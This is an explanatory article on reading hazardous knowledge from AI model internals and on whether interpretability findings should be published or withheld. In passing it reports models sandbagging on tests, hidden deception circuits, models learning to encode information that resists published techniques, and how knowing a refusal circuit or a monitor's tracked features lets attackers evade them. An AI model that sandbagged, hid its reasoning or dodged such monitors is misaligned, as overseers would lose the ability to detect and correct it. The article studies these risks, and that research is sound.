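# Hazardous Knowledge Extracted from the Internals of AI Models

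## How knowledge can be read from inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model's internal numbers encode and how they produce its outputs. People usually find out what a model knows by asking it questions, but researchers who can see inside the model can also record the numbers it computes while it processes a text, an image or a protein sequence, and work out what those numbers represent. This sometimes reveals knowledge that the model's answers do not show. Much of that knowledge is harmless, and some could be valuable to science or medicine. Some could also be dangerous, because it would help someone make a weapon or build more capable AI.

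*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between the knowledge language models hold and the knowledge they express. The researchers asked three open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and run, about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them right or wrong, and compared ways of ranking right answers above wrong ones. Some rankings used only the probabilities that a model outputs with its answers, while another used a small classifier that read the model's internal numbers. The classifier did better on all three models, with an average relative improvement of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had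 not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had added the correct answer to the list themselves in these cases, so the classifier only recognised it and did not find it.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the list using weights, which are numbers set during training. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes a fact or concept.

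Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the weights end up encoding, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The survey traces attempts to find out what models learn back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton described how a network can spread one concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued what they could recover from a layer's activations, such as the grammatical category of a word or the length of a sentence.

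The simplest approach, reading an activation one entry at a time, works badly because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things, according to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many concepts correspond instead to a direction, which is a particular mixture of entries. The claim that models encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, but cite counterexamples to the strong version, in which all concepts are.

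A probe is a small classifier trained to find one such direction. Suppose an activation had only two entries and a researcher wanted to know whether the text was about music. Training on labelled examples might yield the direction (0.6, -0.2). The probe scores an activation by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results. The activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 - 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, and (0, 1) scores 0.6 × 0 - 0.2 × 1 = -0.2. With any threshold between the two scores, say 0.4, the probe classifies the first text as about music and the second as not.

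Real probes use the same arithmetic on longer lists. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's behaviour, describes a typical way to build a probe that detects correct answers. The researchers pair each question with one correct answer and one wrong answer, preferably a wrong answer the model generated. They feed each pair into the model and save the activation at the last token for every layer. They then train a linear classifier on each layer and keep the layer that best separates right from wrong answers on a separate set of questions. They measure this separation with AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

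Probes have two limits that matter for hazardous knowledge. Someone must first define the concept and label examples of it, so a probe finds only what its maker was looking for. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe detects correlation, so it can succeed on information that is present in the activation but that the model never uses.

Researchers also disagree about how much a probe for correctness reveals. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) detected errors better than earlier methods did by reading activations at the exact tokens of the answer, but the signal did not carry over from one kind of skill to another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that standard detectors fail on some false answers because their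 activations largely overlap with those of true answers. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported a large advantage for activations over answer probabilities, but the paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured is good evidence for short facts about books, products and marriages in fairly small models, but it does not show how wide the gap is for harder knowledge.

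### Sparse autoencoders, features and circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from 2026, sets out the usual form, which comes down to two equations:

z = σ(W_e x + b_e)

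x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here x is the activation, with n entries. The encoder multiplies it by a table of learned numbers, W_e, adds a learned offset, b_e, and applies σ, a simple rule such as setting every negative number to zero. The result, z, has m entries, most of them zero, where m is much larger than n. The decoder then uses a second table, W_d, and a second offset, b_d, to reconstruct the activation as x̂. Each column of W_d is one dictionary item, and each entry of z is the amount of that item used in x̂.

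One common version of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is ‖x - x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets how heavily they count. For example, if a dictionary has three items, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the SAE could reconstruct the activation (1.6, 1.2) exactly in two ways. It could use the first two items, with coefficients 1.6 and 1.2, which sum to 2.8, or the third item alone, with coefficient 2. Using the third item alone gives a lower loss because the second term is smaller. Researchers hope that an item that is repeatedly useful in this way stands for something real.

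Such a dictionary item is an example of a feature, a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable concept. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the later edition of a 2024 paper, describes the method for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For any given token, only a very small fraction of the dictionary's items are active, and together they approximately account for the whole activation.

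The SAE does not label its features, so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and guess what they have in common. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, calls a feature interpretable when its values track whether a single concept is present. In a harmless example from clinical research, *Glyph* (2026) extracted concepts from models of patient data and tried to explain those statistically linked to future disease. For radiology reports, 88.6% of these concepts passed the study's interpretability test, and 76.6% of the explanations held up at one outside site and 86.7% at another. The researchers expected a high rate because the reports already describe clinical findings in words.

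SAEs also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million dictionary items into GPT-4, so that the model had to work from the SAE's reconstructions. Its prediction of text fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an SAE contains also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat had one. Failing to find a dangerous concept in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it.

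Features describe what a model encodes, and a circuit partly explains how the model uses that information. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To find one, researchers choose a task and run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is". They copy the activation of one component from the Italy run into the France run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component matters to the task. They repeat this across the network, propose a role for each part of the circuit, and test the proposal with further experiments.

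Researchers can examine a model's internals and recover a method that nobody taught it. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. The network had learned to convert the numbers into sines and cosines and combine them, in effect using the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b - sin a sin b. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. The mathematics was centuries old, but Nanda and colleagues had recovered a working algorithm from the network's weights.

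Some newer methods ask a language model to describe activations in words. One copies an activation from one run into another, where the surrounding text prompts the model to state what the activation contains. Barez and colleagues also cover models trained specifically to answer questions about activations. These descriptions are easier to use than a list of numbers but harder to trust, because the describing model may add information from its own knowledge that the activation does not contain.

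### Microscope AI

If researchers can recover knowledge from a network, a developer might train one solely for that purpose. Microscope AI is the proposal to train a powerful model and study its internals for knowledge, without using it as an agent that takes actions in the world. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, called the account pretty accurate in a comment on the post. He credited the term to Nick Cammarata and said that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

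Olah used Google Translate as an example. People normally type in a sentence and take the translation, but a microscope would give them access to what the system had picked up about language while learning to translate. The attraction was safety, since agents can do damage by acting, whereas a microscope leaves every action to the people who read it. Olah nevertheless thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he placed most of his hopes for interpretability in other uses, especially checking models for problems before release.

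Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, was intrigued but not convinced. He pointed to the board game go, where programs stronger than any human had changed how people played. Players had learned from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning, but Filan knew of no new go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking at the programs' internals. A better example has since come from chess, where researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

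Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examined microscope AI more closely. He judged each proposal on whether its training objective was good, whether the model would really pursue it, whether a developer in a race could afford the training, and whether the finished system would be useful enough. In his version of microscope AI, developers would first train a predictive model while checking that it did nothing except predict, and then use what they learned from its internals to guide human decisions. The check might be hard, because a model that can predict the best action in a situation may have to search for that action, which is the kind of computation the check is meant to exclude.

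For Hubinger, perhaps the biggest open question about microscope AI was how useful it would be, since some jobs need a system that acts. He argued in its favour that it could give people the knowledge to safely build other systems for those jobs. But even if careful builders are the first to learn how to build capable systems, that knowledge can spread to others, and whether it is used safely depends on who uses it.

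Hubinger gave a plainer warning in the same paper about a related proposal, "STEM AI", in which developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics and keep it from modelling humans. Such a model could produce great benefits, such as cures for major illnesses. It could also, he wrote, yield powerful technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned, that is, to do what people want. He reasoned that a model that cannot think about humans cannot help align AI to them. The argument applies only partly to microscope AI, which might teach people about alignment too, but scientific knowledge and safety knowledge could still advance at different speeds.

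### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. If a researcher misreads a feature, the resulting claim may mislead people, but it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because it is false.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea whose details a capable person could work out alone. An attention hazard arises when discussion draws attention to a potent possibility, even one already published. Interpretability research could create any of these hazards. A paper might give the details of what a model encodes, outline a method, or only announce that a model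 has learned something dangerous. Bostrom thought the benefits of such information often outweigh the risk, so he did not conclude that people should generally suppress it. He also warned that clumsy secrecy can reveal to an adversary where to look.

Researchers reading a model's internals could extract two kinds of hazardous knowledge. One is weapons-relevant science, such as biology or chemistry that would help someone cause mass harm. The other is the capability insight, which is knowledge of an algorithm or training method that helps build more capable AI. A small group with the skill and materials might misuse a piece of biology, while an insight about training is worth most to organisations that already have large amounts of computing power. A capability insight is also closer to what Bostrom called a development hazard, in which progress in a field creates new powers whose consequences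 may be bad even without any particular enemy. He gave AI as one example.

Ordinary interpretability work can reveal ways to make models more capable. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways that understanding a model could help improve it, such as skipping computations that do not affect the output or choosing better training data. *Mechanist* (2026) presents an automated system for investigating the mechanisms of AI models, with a library of 32 analysis methods. Its developers report that the system uncovered previously unrecognised risks in models deployed in scientific laboratories and improved models' capabilities. A rule that allowed only the safety findings would be hard to apply to such a tool, because both kinds of result come from the same analysis.

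### Why knowledge may not appear in answers

A model's answers may not show all the knowledge it contains, for three reasons. First, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training mostly makes shallow changes, which a little further training can undo. Second, developers use unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge, or at least to stop the model from showing it. Third, a model may deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

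In other cases, the model cannot put its knowledge into words, even though it has no reason to withhold the answer. This seems to be why some correct answers never appeared in 1,000 attempts, since the questions were innocuous. Central Banking's *AI models 'know more than they say'* reports that economists at the Bank of England describe something similar. A language model may be unable to state the share of mortgages in arrears in Orange County, California, when asked, yet its activations can hold information that prompting does not reach. Better prompts or more samples may draw out some of this knowledge, but a filter on answers makes no difference because there is no answer to filter.

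Other models do not work in language. AlphaZero outputs chess moves, and a biological foundation model (a large model trained on protein, DNA or cell data) outputs sequences, structures or scores. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image network that predicted judges' decisions from defendants' mugshots. Researchers then studied the network to learn how facial features affect judgments. These systems cannot explain what they have learned or refuse a question. To find out what a protein model has learned about biology, people have to study its predictions or read its activations.

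## The case for publishing what interpretability finds

Supporters of openness think researchers should normally publish what they learn from a model's internals, even though this knowledge can help someone attack a model or build a stronger one. They argue that interpretability is a young field in which researchers make many mistakes, and that researchers can't correct those mistakes, or advance the field fast enough for it to be useful, if every group keeps its results to itself.

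### Checking claims about models

Even careful explanations of small networks have turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe one case involving networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical rules for combining things, such as modular addition. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues used one branch of algebra to explain the algorithm these networks had learned. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations had gaps and offered a broader one that covers both. Each correction required a later team to read and test the earlier work.

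Such mistakes matter more when a company uses interpretability to argue that its product is safe. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines only 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, though one could exist in the other 70%. They want researchers to state exactly what they examined, but outsiders can judge such a statement only if they can see the method, and ideally run it themselves.

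Organisations already check some of each other's findings. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended recent work on circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. Writing alongside the results, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology because the mechanisms in both emerge without anyone programming them.

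### Building on shared tools

Anthropic's release of circuit-tracing software shows how much one group can depend on others. Two researchers in the company's fellowship programme wrote the software, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what models encode. The circuit maps for Google's open-weight Gemma models rely on transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that imitate part of a model's computation. Anthropic hoped the release would help more people study language models and improve the tools.

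Few outsiders could build interpretability tools like these themselves. To make Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. A university group that downloads the tools can start looking for risky behaviour without paying for the storage or training.

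Publishing also helps the field recruit. Students and researchers outside a few well-connected groups cannot build on a document that circulates privately, and academics need publications for their careers. Grant-makers and universities are more likely to take a field seriously if they can read its work. Researchers also have more reason to check a result carefully if they expect strangers to read it.

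Far more people work on making AI more capable than on understanding it, so supporters also expect a published result to help the smaller group proportionately more. They add that academics who take up interpretability would otherwise have published something else, perhaps on capabilities. They also argue that interpretability tools, like other software, improve when many users find faults and make small changes. This last argument is weaker if progress depends on one decisive insight, because a small group could then work on it privately and lose much less by not publishing.

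### Finding out which dangerous knowledge a model holds

Questions alone may not reveal everything a model knows, so developers looking for dangerous knowledge have a reason to look inside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this reasoning to biological and cyber weapons in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that it is very difficult to stop models from learning dangerous information or from divulging it. Developers can filter what a model says, but people can trick it in a huge number of ways, and developers learn of each one only when someone finds it. He thought that if researchers could see inside the model, they might block all such tricks systematically and also "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have".

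Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that developers could use to check a model for deception, security flaws and other problems. Anthropic had tried a small version of this. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

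A complete inventory of a model's knowledge was far off when Amodei wrote. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found at most about 3% of them. Such an incomplete inspection could show that a model encodes a particular dangerous concept, but not that it encodes no others. Sharkey and colleagues list it as an open question whether interpretability can reliably detect sandbagging.

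This argument supports doing the research more strongly than it supports publishing the results. The developer needs to know what an inspection found, and a regulator may too, but neither has to tell the public. Amodei proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not discuss whether companies should publish the dangerous knowledge that such tests uncover.

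### Who understands the models if results stay secret

An organisation that keeps a result secret still has it. The largest developers have the most capable models and the computing power to study them, so if they publish nothing, they may be the only ones who understand how those models work. Opponents of open publication would rather share sensitive insights within a network of people who promise not to use them to build stronger AI. Some other groups would then understand the models too, but somebody would have to choose the members, and newcomers would find it hard to prove that they belonged.

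In an essay, Amodei said that he wanted many more academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability, and that much of this work does not need huge computing resources. He also said that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain a unique advantage, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves. A company in this position gains from sharing its tools, because outsiders will improve them, but it may also gain from keeping its most useful results private. Supporters of openness therefore cannot count on developers to share the results that would most help competitors catch up.

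### The risk of speeding up AI development

Publication could also help people build more capable AI. Alignment researchers debated this publicly in 2023 and distinguished several ways it might happen. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly produce a better network. A discovery about how existing models work might give someone else the idea for a new design. Interpretability tools could also reduce trial and error, since a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner.

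Researchers disagree about how often interpretability has led to such gains. Even if they have been rare, that might not be reassuring, because the methods may have revealed too little either to improve a model or to make it safe. If so, the risk would grow as the methods became more useful.

Publication has other drawbacks. A developer could train a model against a published test for deception until the model passed, without making it honest. Barez and colleagues worry that sufficiently capable models could learn to encode information in ways that resist published techniques. Amodei compared interpretability to a hidden exam, and advised developers to be very hesitant about training production models directly on its outputs. Publication may also add to excitement about AI, though probably much less than new products do.

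Nobody can reliably take back a result once it is online, and most people who read a widely shared machine-learning paper do not work on safety. The harm is also likely to be concentrated in a few papers, so a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If one publication in a hundred does serious damage, a researcher who publishes five papers has about a 95% chance (0.99^5) of seeing no serious damage from any of them.

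If people need interpretability to detect deceptive models, delaying it by withholding results could be worse than speeding up AI somewhat by publishing them. Progress based on understanding how models work might also produce models that people understand better than ones built by trial and error. This advantage might not last, because other developers could keep modifying the new designs until they were hard to interpret again.

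Whether to publish depends on the result, mainly on how much it would help alignment compared with capabilities. Publishing one more circuit of a familiar type carries very little risk. A better probe also seems fairly safe, since it detects information without suggesting a new way to build models. A basic insight into how networks learn could change how everyone trains them, so its discoverers would have more reason to show it first to a few trusted people. They could later share it on a specialist forum, then in a preprint or at a conference, reaching a larger and more varied readership at each step.

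This approach is sensible but difficult to follow, because researchers must predict what strangers will do with their work. Some supporters of openness would instead withhold a result only when they had a specific reason to expect harm. Under this standard, a physicist might withhold the finding that a certain material would help build a bomb, but would not stop publishing physics because of a vague possibility that it might one day help build bombs.

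### Publishing a method and publishing a finding

Most of the case for openness is about methods, which are procedures that researchers can use on many models, such as ways to train probes or trace circuits. A finding is what they learn by using a method on a particular model. Most findings are as harmless as the methods, but a dangerous one might be a fact about a pathogen that a biological model has learned and biologists do not yet know.

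The arguments for publishing a finding like that are much weaker. A small group of vetted experts could check it privately, and other safety researchers could reuse the method without knowing what it had revealed. A developer can also inspect its own model without publishing anything. But the public then can't judge whether the developer and its chosen experts are telling the truth. Publishing the method and a summary of the results would partly fix this, although, as Bostrom warned, merely announcing that a dangerous possibility exists can draw attention to it.

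In their survey, Barez and colleagues defend openness while accepting part of this distinction. They call interpretability techniques inherently dual-use, meaning that they serve attack as well as defence. Publishing the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests could help an attacker with access to the model write requests that do not activate that circuit. Attackers who know which features a safety monitor tracks could likewise avoid triggering them. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold those analyses when warranted. Researchers who discover how a deployed model fails should work with its developer to fix the problem before releasing the details.

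They nevertheless reject restrictions on interpretability research itself. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets independent researchers repeat the work and discover failures that might otherwise stay hidden. They also want developers to test safeguards against adversaries who know exactly how the safeguards work, so that safety does not depend on secrecy.

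That reasoning works best for flaws that somebody can fix. Describing a weakness in a safeguard is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it, but a developer cannot fix a fact about a pathogen. Publishing such a fact might help doctors prepare a vaccine or treatment, but this could take much longer than misuse. The survey's advice to hold back some analyses could extend to these facts, but its examples concern attacks on models and their safeguards, so it offers little guidance on when scientific knowledge is too dangerous to publish.

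Some researchers already publish their findings without releasing harmful material. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of what evidence should count when researchers assign a role to part of a model, acknowledges that sharper methods for locating and changing behaviour could help people manipulate models. The researchers published aggregate results from simple prompts and a small controlled model, and released no harmful prompts. They gave up little, because their argument was about standards of evidence. Researchers whose main result was the dangerous knowledge would have much less left to publish.

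The separation is also less secure than it looks. If a model's weights are public, anyone with the skill and computing power can apply a published method to it and may recover a withheld finding. Releasing a trained SAE makes this easier, because its dictionary contains every feature it has learned, including features nobody has examined. Withholding a finding about an open-weight model may therefore delay other people only until they work out what to look for and repeat the analysis.

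For capability insights, the distinction between a finding about a model and a usable method can disappear. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered from a small network described how that network worked, but anyone could also use it. If researchers studying a frontier model's internals found a better way to learn or reason, publishing it would give others a method for building stronger AI. The worry about concentrated power is also most serious here, because a developer that kept such a finding secret could still use it.

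## The case for keeping some findings closed

Some researchers who want more interpretability research also want part of it to stay private. Nate Soares (2023) argued for this in a short post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had publicly supported interpretability for years and still did, but he did not think all of it should happen in the open indefinitely. He encouraged researchers to keep their work closed if they came to understand something that could significantly advance the most capable AI.

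In 2023, Soares was not asking the field to stop publishing. He guessed that it was not yet close to any such insight, and he thought it needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder this. He also considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private. But he thought researchers would have to understand models very well to make a real difference to the danger from advanced AI, and he expected them to stumble on serious improvements before they understood enough to make the models safe. They would therefore need to start working privately before they reached that level of understanding.

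He acknowledged that this would slow research. He also accepted that open publication could in principle bring advanced AI sooner and still improve the odds of a good outcome, though he suspected it would not. To limit the harm from secrecy, he proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and commit not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

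### The argument step by step

Soares left parts of the argument unstated. Combined with what other supporters of closure have written, it goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding how a model does something makes it easier to build a model that does it better.
2. More people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so most of the people able to use a published insight will use it for capabilities.
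3. Nobody can take an insight back after publishing it.
4. As interpretability succeeds, its insights become more useful to developers, so researchers need stronger reasons to publish them.

Several commenters on Soares's post doubted that understanding models does much to improve them. One knew of only two papers in which interpretability had led to advances in language models, both from the same lab. This commenter thought that, apart from larger scale, most progress had come from modifying a design and checking whether it performed better. But a conversation had made the commenter less confident, because trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, so developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas.

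Another commenter thought the link was almost unavoidable, because the ability to steer a powerful AI system is itself a powerful capability. If that is right, closure would apply to much of the most useful safety research, not just a few unusual insights. The commenter accepted this and suggested that researchers "go dark" once their work looked promising, using non-disclosure agreements, lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet.

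The claim that capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers can support either side. Beren (2023) accepts it in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, but concludes that safety researchers should share more, because with so many people looking for ways to improve AI, somebody has probably already tried any given idea. Failed experiments rarely get published, so an idea can look new even after several doctoral students have abandoned it. Beren often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, and later learned that it had been in the public literature for years, with very mixed evidence that it worked.

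This is a good reason to distrust ideas anyone could have thought up at a desk. It applies less to what researchers discover inside a leading model, since few people have access to such models and the tools to study them.

Critics do not generally deny that publication is irreversible, but they point out that secrecy also does lasting damage. Beren has seen research lose all relevance because nobody released it for others to build on. A commenter on Soares's post compared two futures, each five years away. In the first, open interpretability tools have advanced capabilities by six months, but everyone can inspect their models fairly easily and does so. In the second, capabilities are six months behind and the tools do not exist. The commenter preferred the first because tools need many users to become good.

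Soares could accept much of this. Researchers could release a software library that thousands of people improve while withholding one insight about how to design a network. But tools and insights are not always separable, since a tool that finds a model's faults can also help developers make it more capable.

Keeping findings closed may also change who leads AI development. One commenter argued that if the researchers who worry about safety keep their insights to themselves, the fastest progress will come from teams that share freely and expect AI to turn out safe without special effort. Soares would presumably answer that publishing gives those teams the insights too.

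### Deciding what to withhold

Soares did not say how researchers should recognise an insight that could significantly advance capabilities. An essay written for a 2023 contest on AI risk proposed some rules of thumb. It counted interpretability work as dangerous if the work made AI more capable without making it more aligned. By this standard, work would be dangerous if it gave a clearer picture of a model's thinking but no reliable way to change it, or if it made powerful models easier to train. Work that helps people steer a model would be less dangerous.

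These rules would classify much ordinary research as dangerous. A probe that detects deception reads the model without changing it, yet a developer could use its results to decide against releasing the model. One reader also noticed that the rules did not match the definition. A project that makes training more efficient breaks the rules no matter how much it helps alignment, whereas the definition allows for projects that do both.

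The essay also described a hypothetical laboratory that studies AI models and releases nothing, so its work can't make anyone else's models safer. If it shares results with a few trusted leading developers, they may use them to make their models more capable, and if it publishes, everyone else can too. This is a difficulty for Soares's network, because the organisations with the most advanced models to protect are also the ones best able to exploit an insight.

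Beren would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants secrecy. In Beren's view, researchers should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The idea should also work on real systems at scale, not already be reasonably well known in the field, and have no implications for safety. Beren would still withhold a completely new technique that made training 100 times faster.

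Almost no interpretability insight would meet all four conditions, because learning how a model works nearly always has some bearing on safety. Soares is worried about exactly the insights that help with both safety and capabilities. Requiring evidence is also a problem, because researchers may have to build and test a more capable system to show that an idea is dangerous. Beren answers that without such tests, people never learn which of their ideas work and so keep overestimating them.

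Someone replying to Beren suggested an easier option for an idea that might advance capabilities. A researcher who has other useful alignment work can leave the idea alone until someone else publishes it, and loses nothing by waiting if the idea was wrong.

### Conjecture's secrecy policy

Conjecture, a London AI alignment company founded in March 2022 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, tried to turn concerns like these into rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set three levels of secrecy. Staff could discuss a secret project only with people named on a written list, a private project only with members of specified groups (such as another safety organisation), and a public project with anyone. The policy generally applied these levels to whole projects, because a few secret projects are easier to keep track of than a hundred secret ideas.

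Conjecture's policy covered only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Its examples included code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, as well as the mere fact that Conjecture was using, or was interested in, a training technique that others had already published. That news could lead other developers to take the technique more seriously, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

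Conjecture put the burden of proof almost exactly opposite to where Beren would. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy, as the "infohazard coordinator", had to justify any refusal. New projects that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress were to start as secret by default. Leahy and every project member had to agree before a project could move from secret to private. Before it could become public, every member had to agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including a senior leader, would lose their job.

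Conjecture justified this strictness with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99^30, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if each person's chance is 90%. The company concluded that secrets shared with the whole staff would leak.

By the same calculation, a network of 200 members across organisations, each 99% reliable, has only about a 13% chance of avoiding a leak. *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a post by a sceptic of secrecy, argues that a secret is stable only if no one, one person or everyone knows it. That overstates the problem, because delaying a leak may still be useful. Conjecture observed that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

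Enforcement would also be harder in a network. A company can dismiss an employee, but Conjecture expected trust between organisations to rest mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which works best while the field is small. Soares's proposal also asks members not to use what they learn. Outsiders may notice a leak, but a developer could use an insight to train its next model without anyone else knowing.

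Readers who commented on Conjecture's policy predicted that it would be slow. Every member of a secret project had to agree before it could become private, so each additional member made the change harder. Outside reviewers might take months over a decision that should take days. And if only Leahy knew everything, he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, so one reader suggested letting a second person know all the secrets. Conjecture had itself foreseen that being unable to talk about their work could isolate its employees, many of whom were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, and that this might also make them more likely to reveal a secret.

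The policy did not spread as Conjecture had hoped. By November 2022 it was binding on all staff, but Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Developers elsewhere kept releasing more capable models. In the same review, Conjecture decided to keep hazardous projects closed but publish its other research faster, even when unpolished, to get more criticism.

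That exception soon made some of its work hard to judge. Conjecture withheld details under the policy when it moved to Cognitive Emulation, a new plan to build AI that reasons in limited, humanlike ways. Outside researchers asked for a concrete research path and complained that they could not tell whether the plan was viable. The company also went on to build what Conjecture's *Our Story* calls state-of-the-art language models. This did not break the secrecy policy, which restricted only what staff could tell other people. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end.

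Beren, who had worked at Conjecture, described how strong secrecy norms go wrong, without naming any organisation. Claiming to have a hazardous idea makes a person look brilliant and responsible, and others cannot show that the idea is worthless because they cannot see it. Access to secrets also becomes a mark of status. Conjecture's policy had stated that it was not one, but a written rule may do little to stop colleagues from treating it that way. Beren also warned that leaders could use secret reasons to deflect questions or isolate staff, and that a trusted inner group would be overwhelmed with requests to assess ideas. Secrecy can also concentrate power in one organisation when no other has an important insight that it holds.

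Conjecture's experience is limited evidence against closure, since it involved one small company that applied secrecy by default. Soares would close only the insights that could significantly advance capabilities. Anthropic's approach is closer to his. It has said it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI, and formally reviews difficult cases.

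### Weapons-relevant science

When a finding is a dangerous fact about a pathogen, one reckless reader with the skill and materials may be enough to cause great harm. Suppose one reader in 100,000 is willing and able to misuse the fact. If 50,000 people read it, the chance that they include at least one such person is 1 - 0.99999^50,000, or about 39%. If 100 people read it, the chance is about 0.1%, even without vetting. These numbers are invented and the real ones are unknown, but a larger audience adds to the risk even when almost everyone in it is responsible.

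The balance between capabilities and safety researchers matters much less for a hazardous finding than for an insight about training. The field's overall progress also matters less, because a single finding could be dangerous while interpretability as a whole remains immature. The benefits of publication differ too, because safety researchers can often use an insight about how models work, but few readers could do anything to protect the public from a new pathogen.

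That publication cannot be undone also matters more, because defenders may need far longer than attackers. In a debate about giving defenders a deadline, such as 90 days, before publishing a dangerous idea, one participant imagined telling the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about a way to cause a pandemic. The agency might reply that people had been working on pandemic prevention for decades and would not finish soon.

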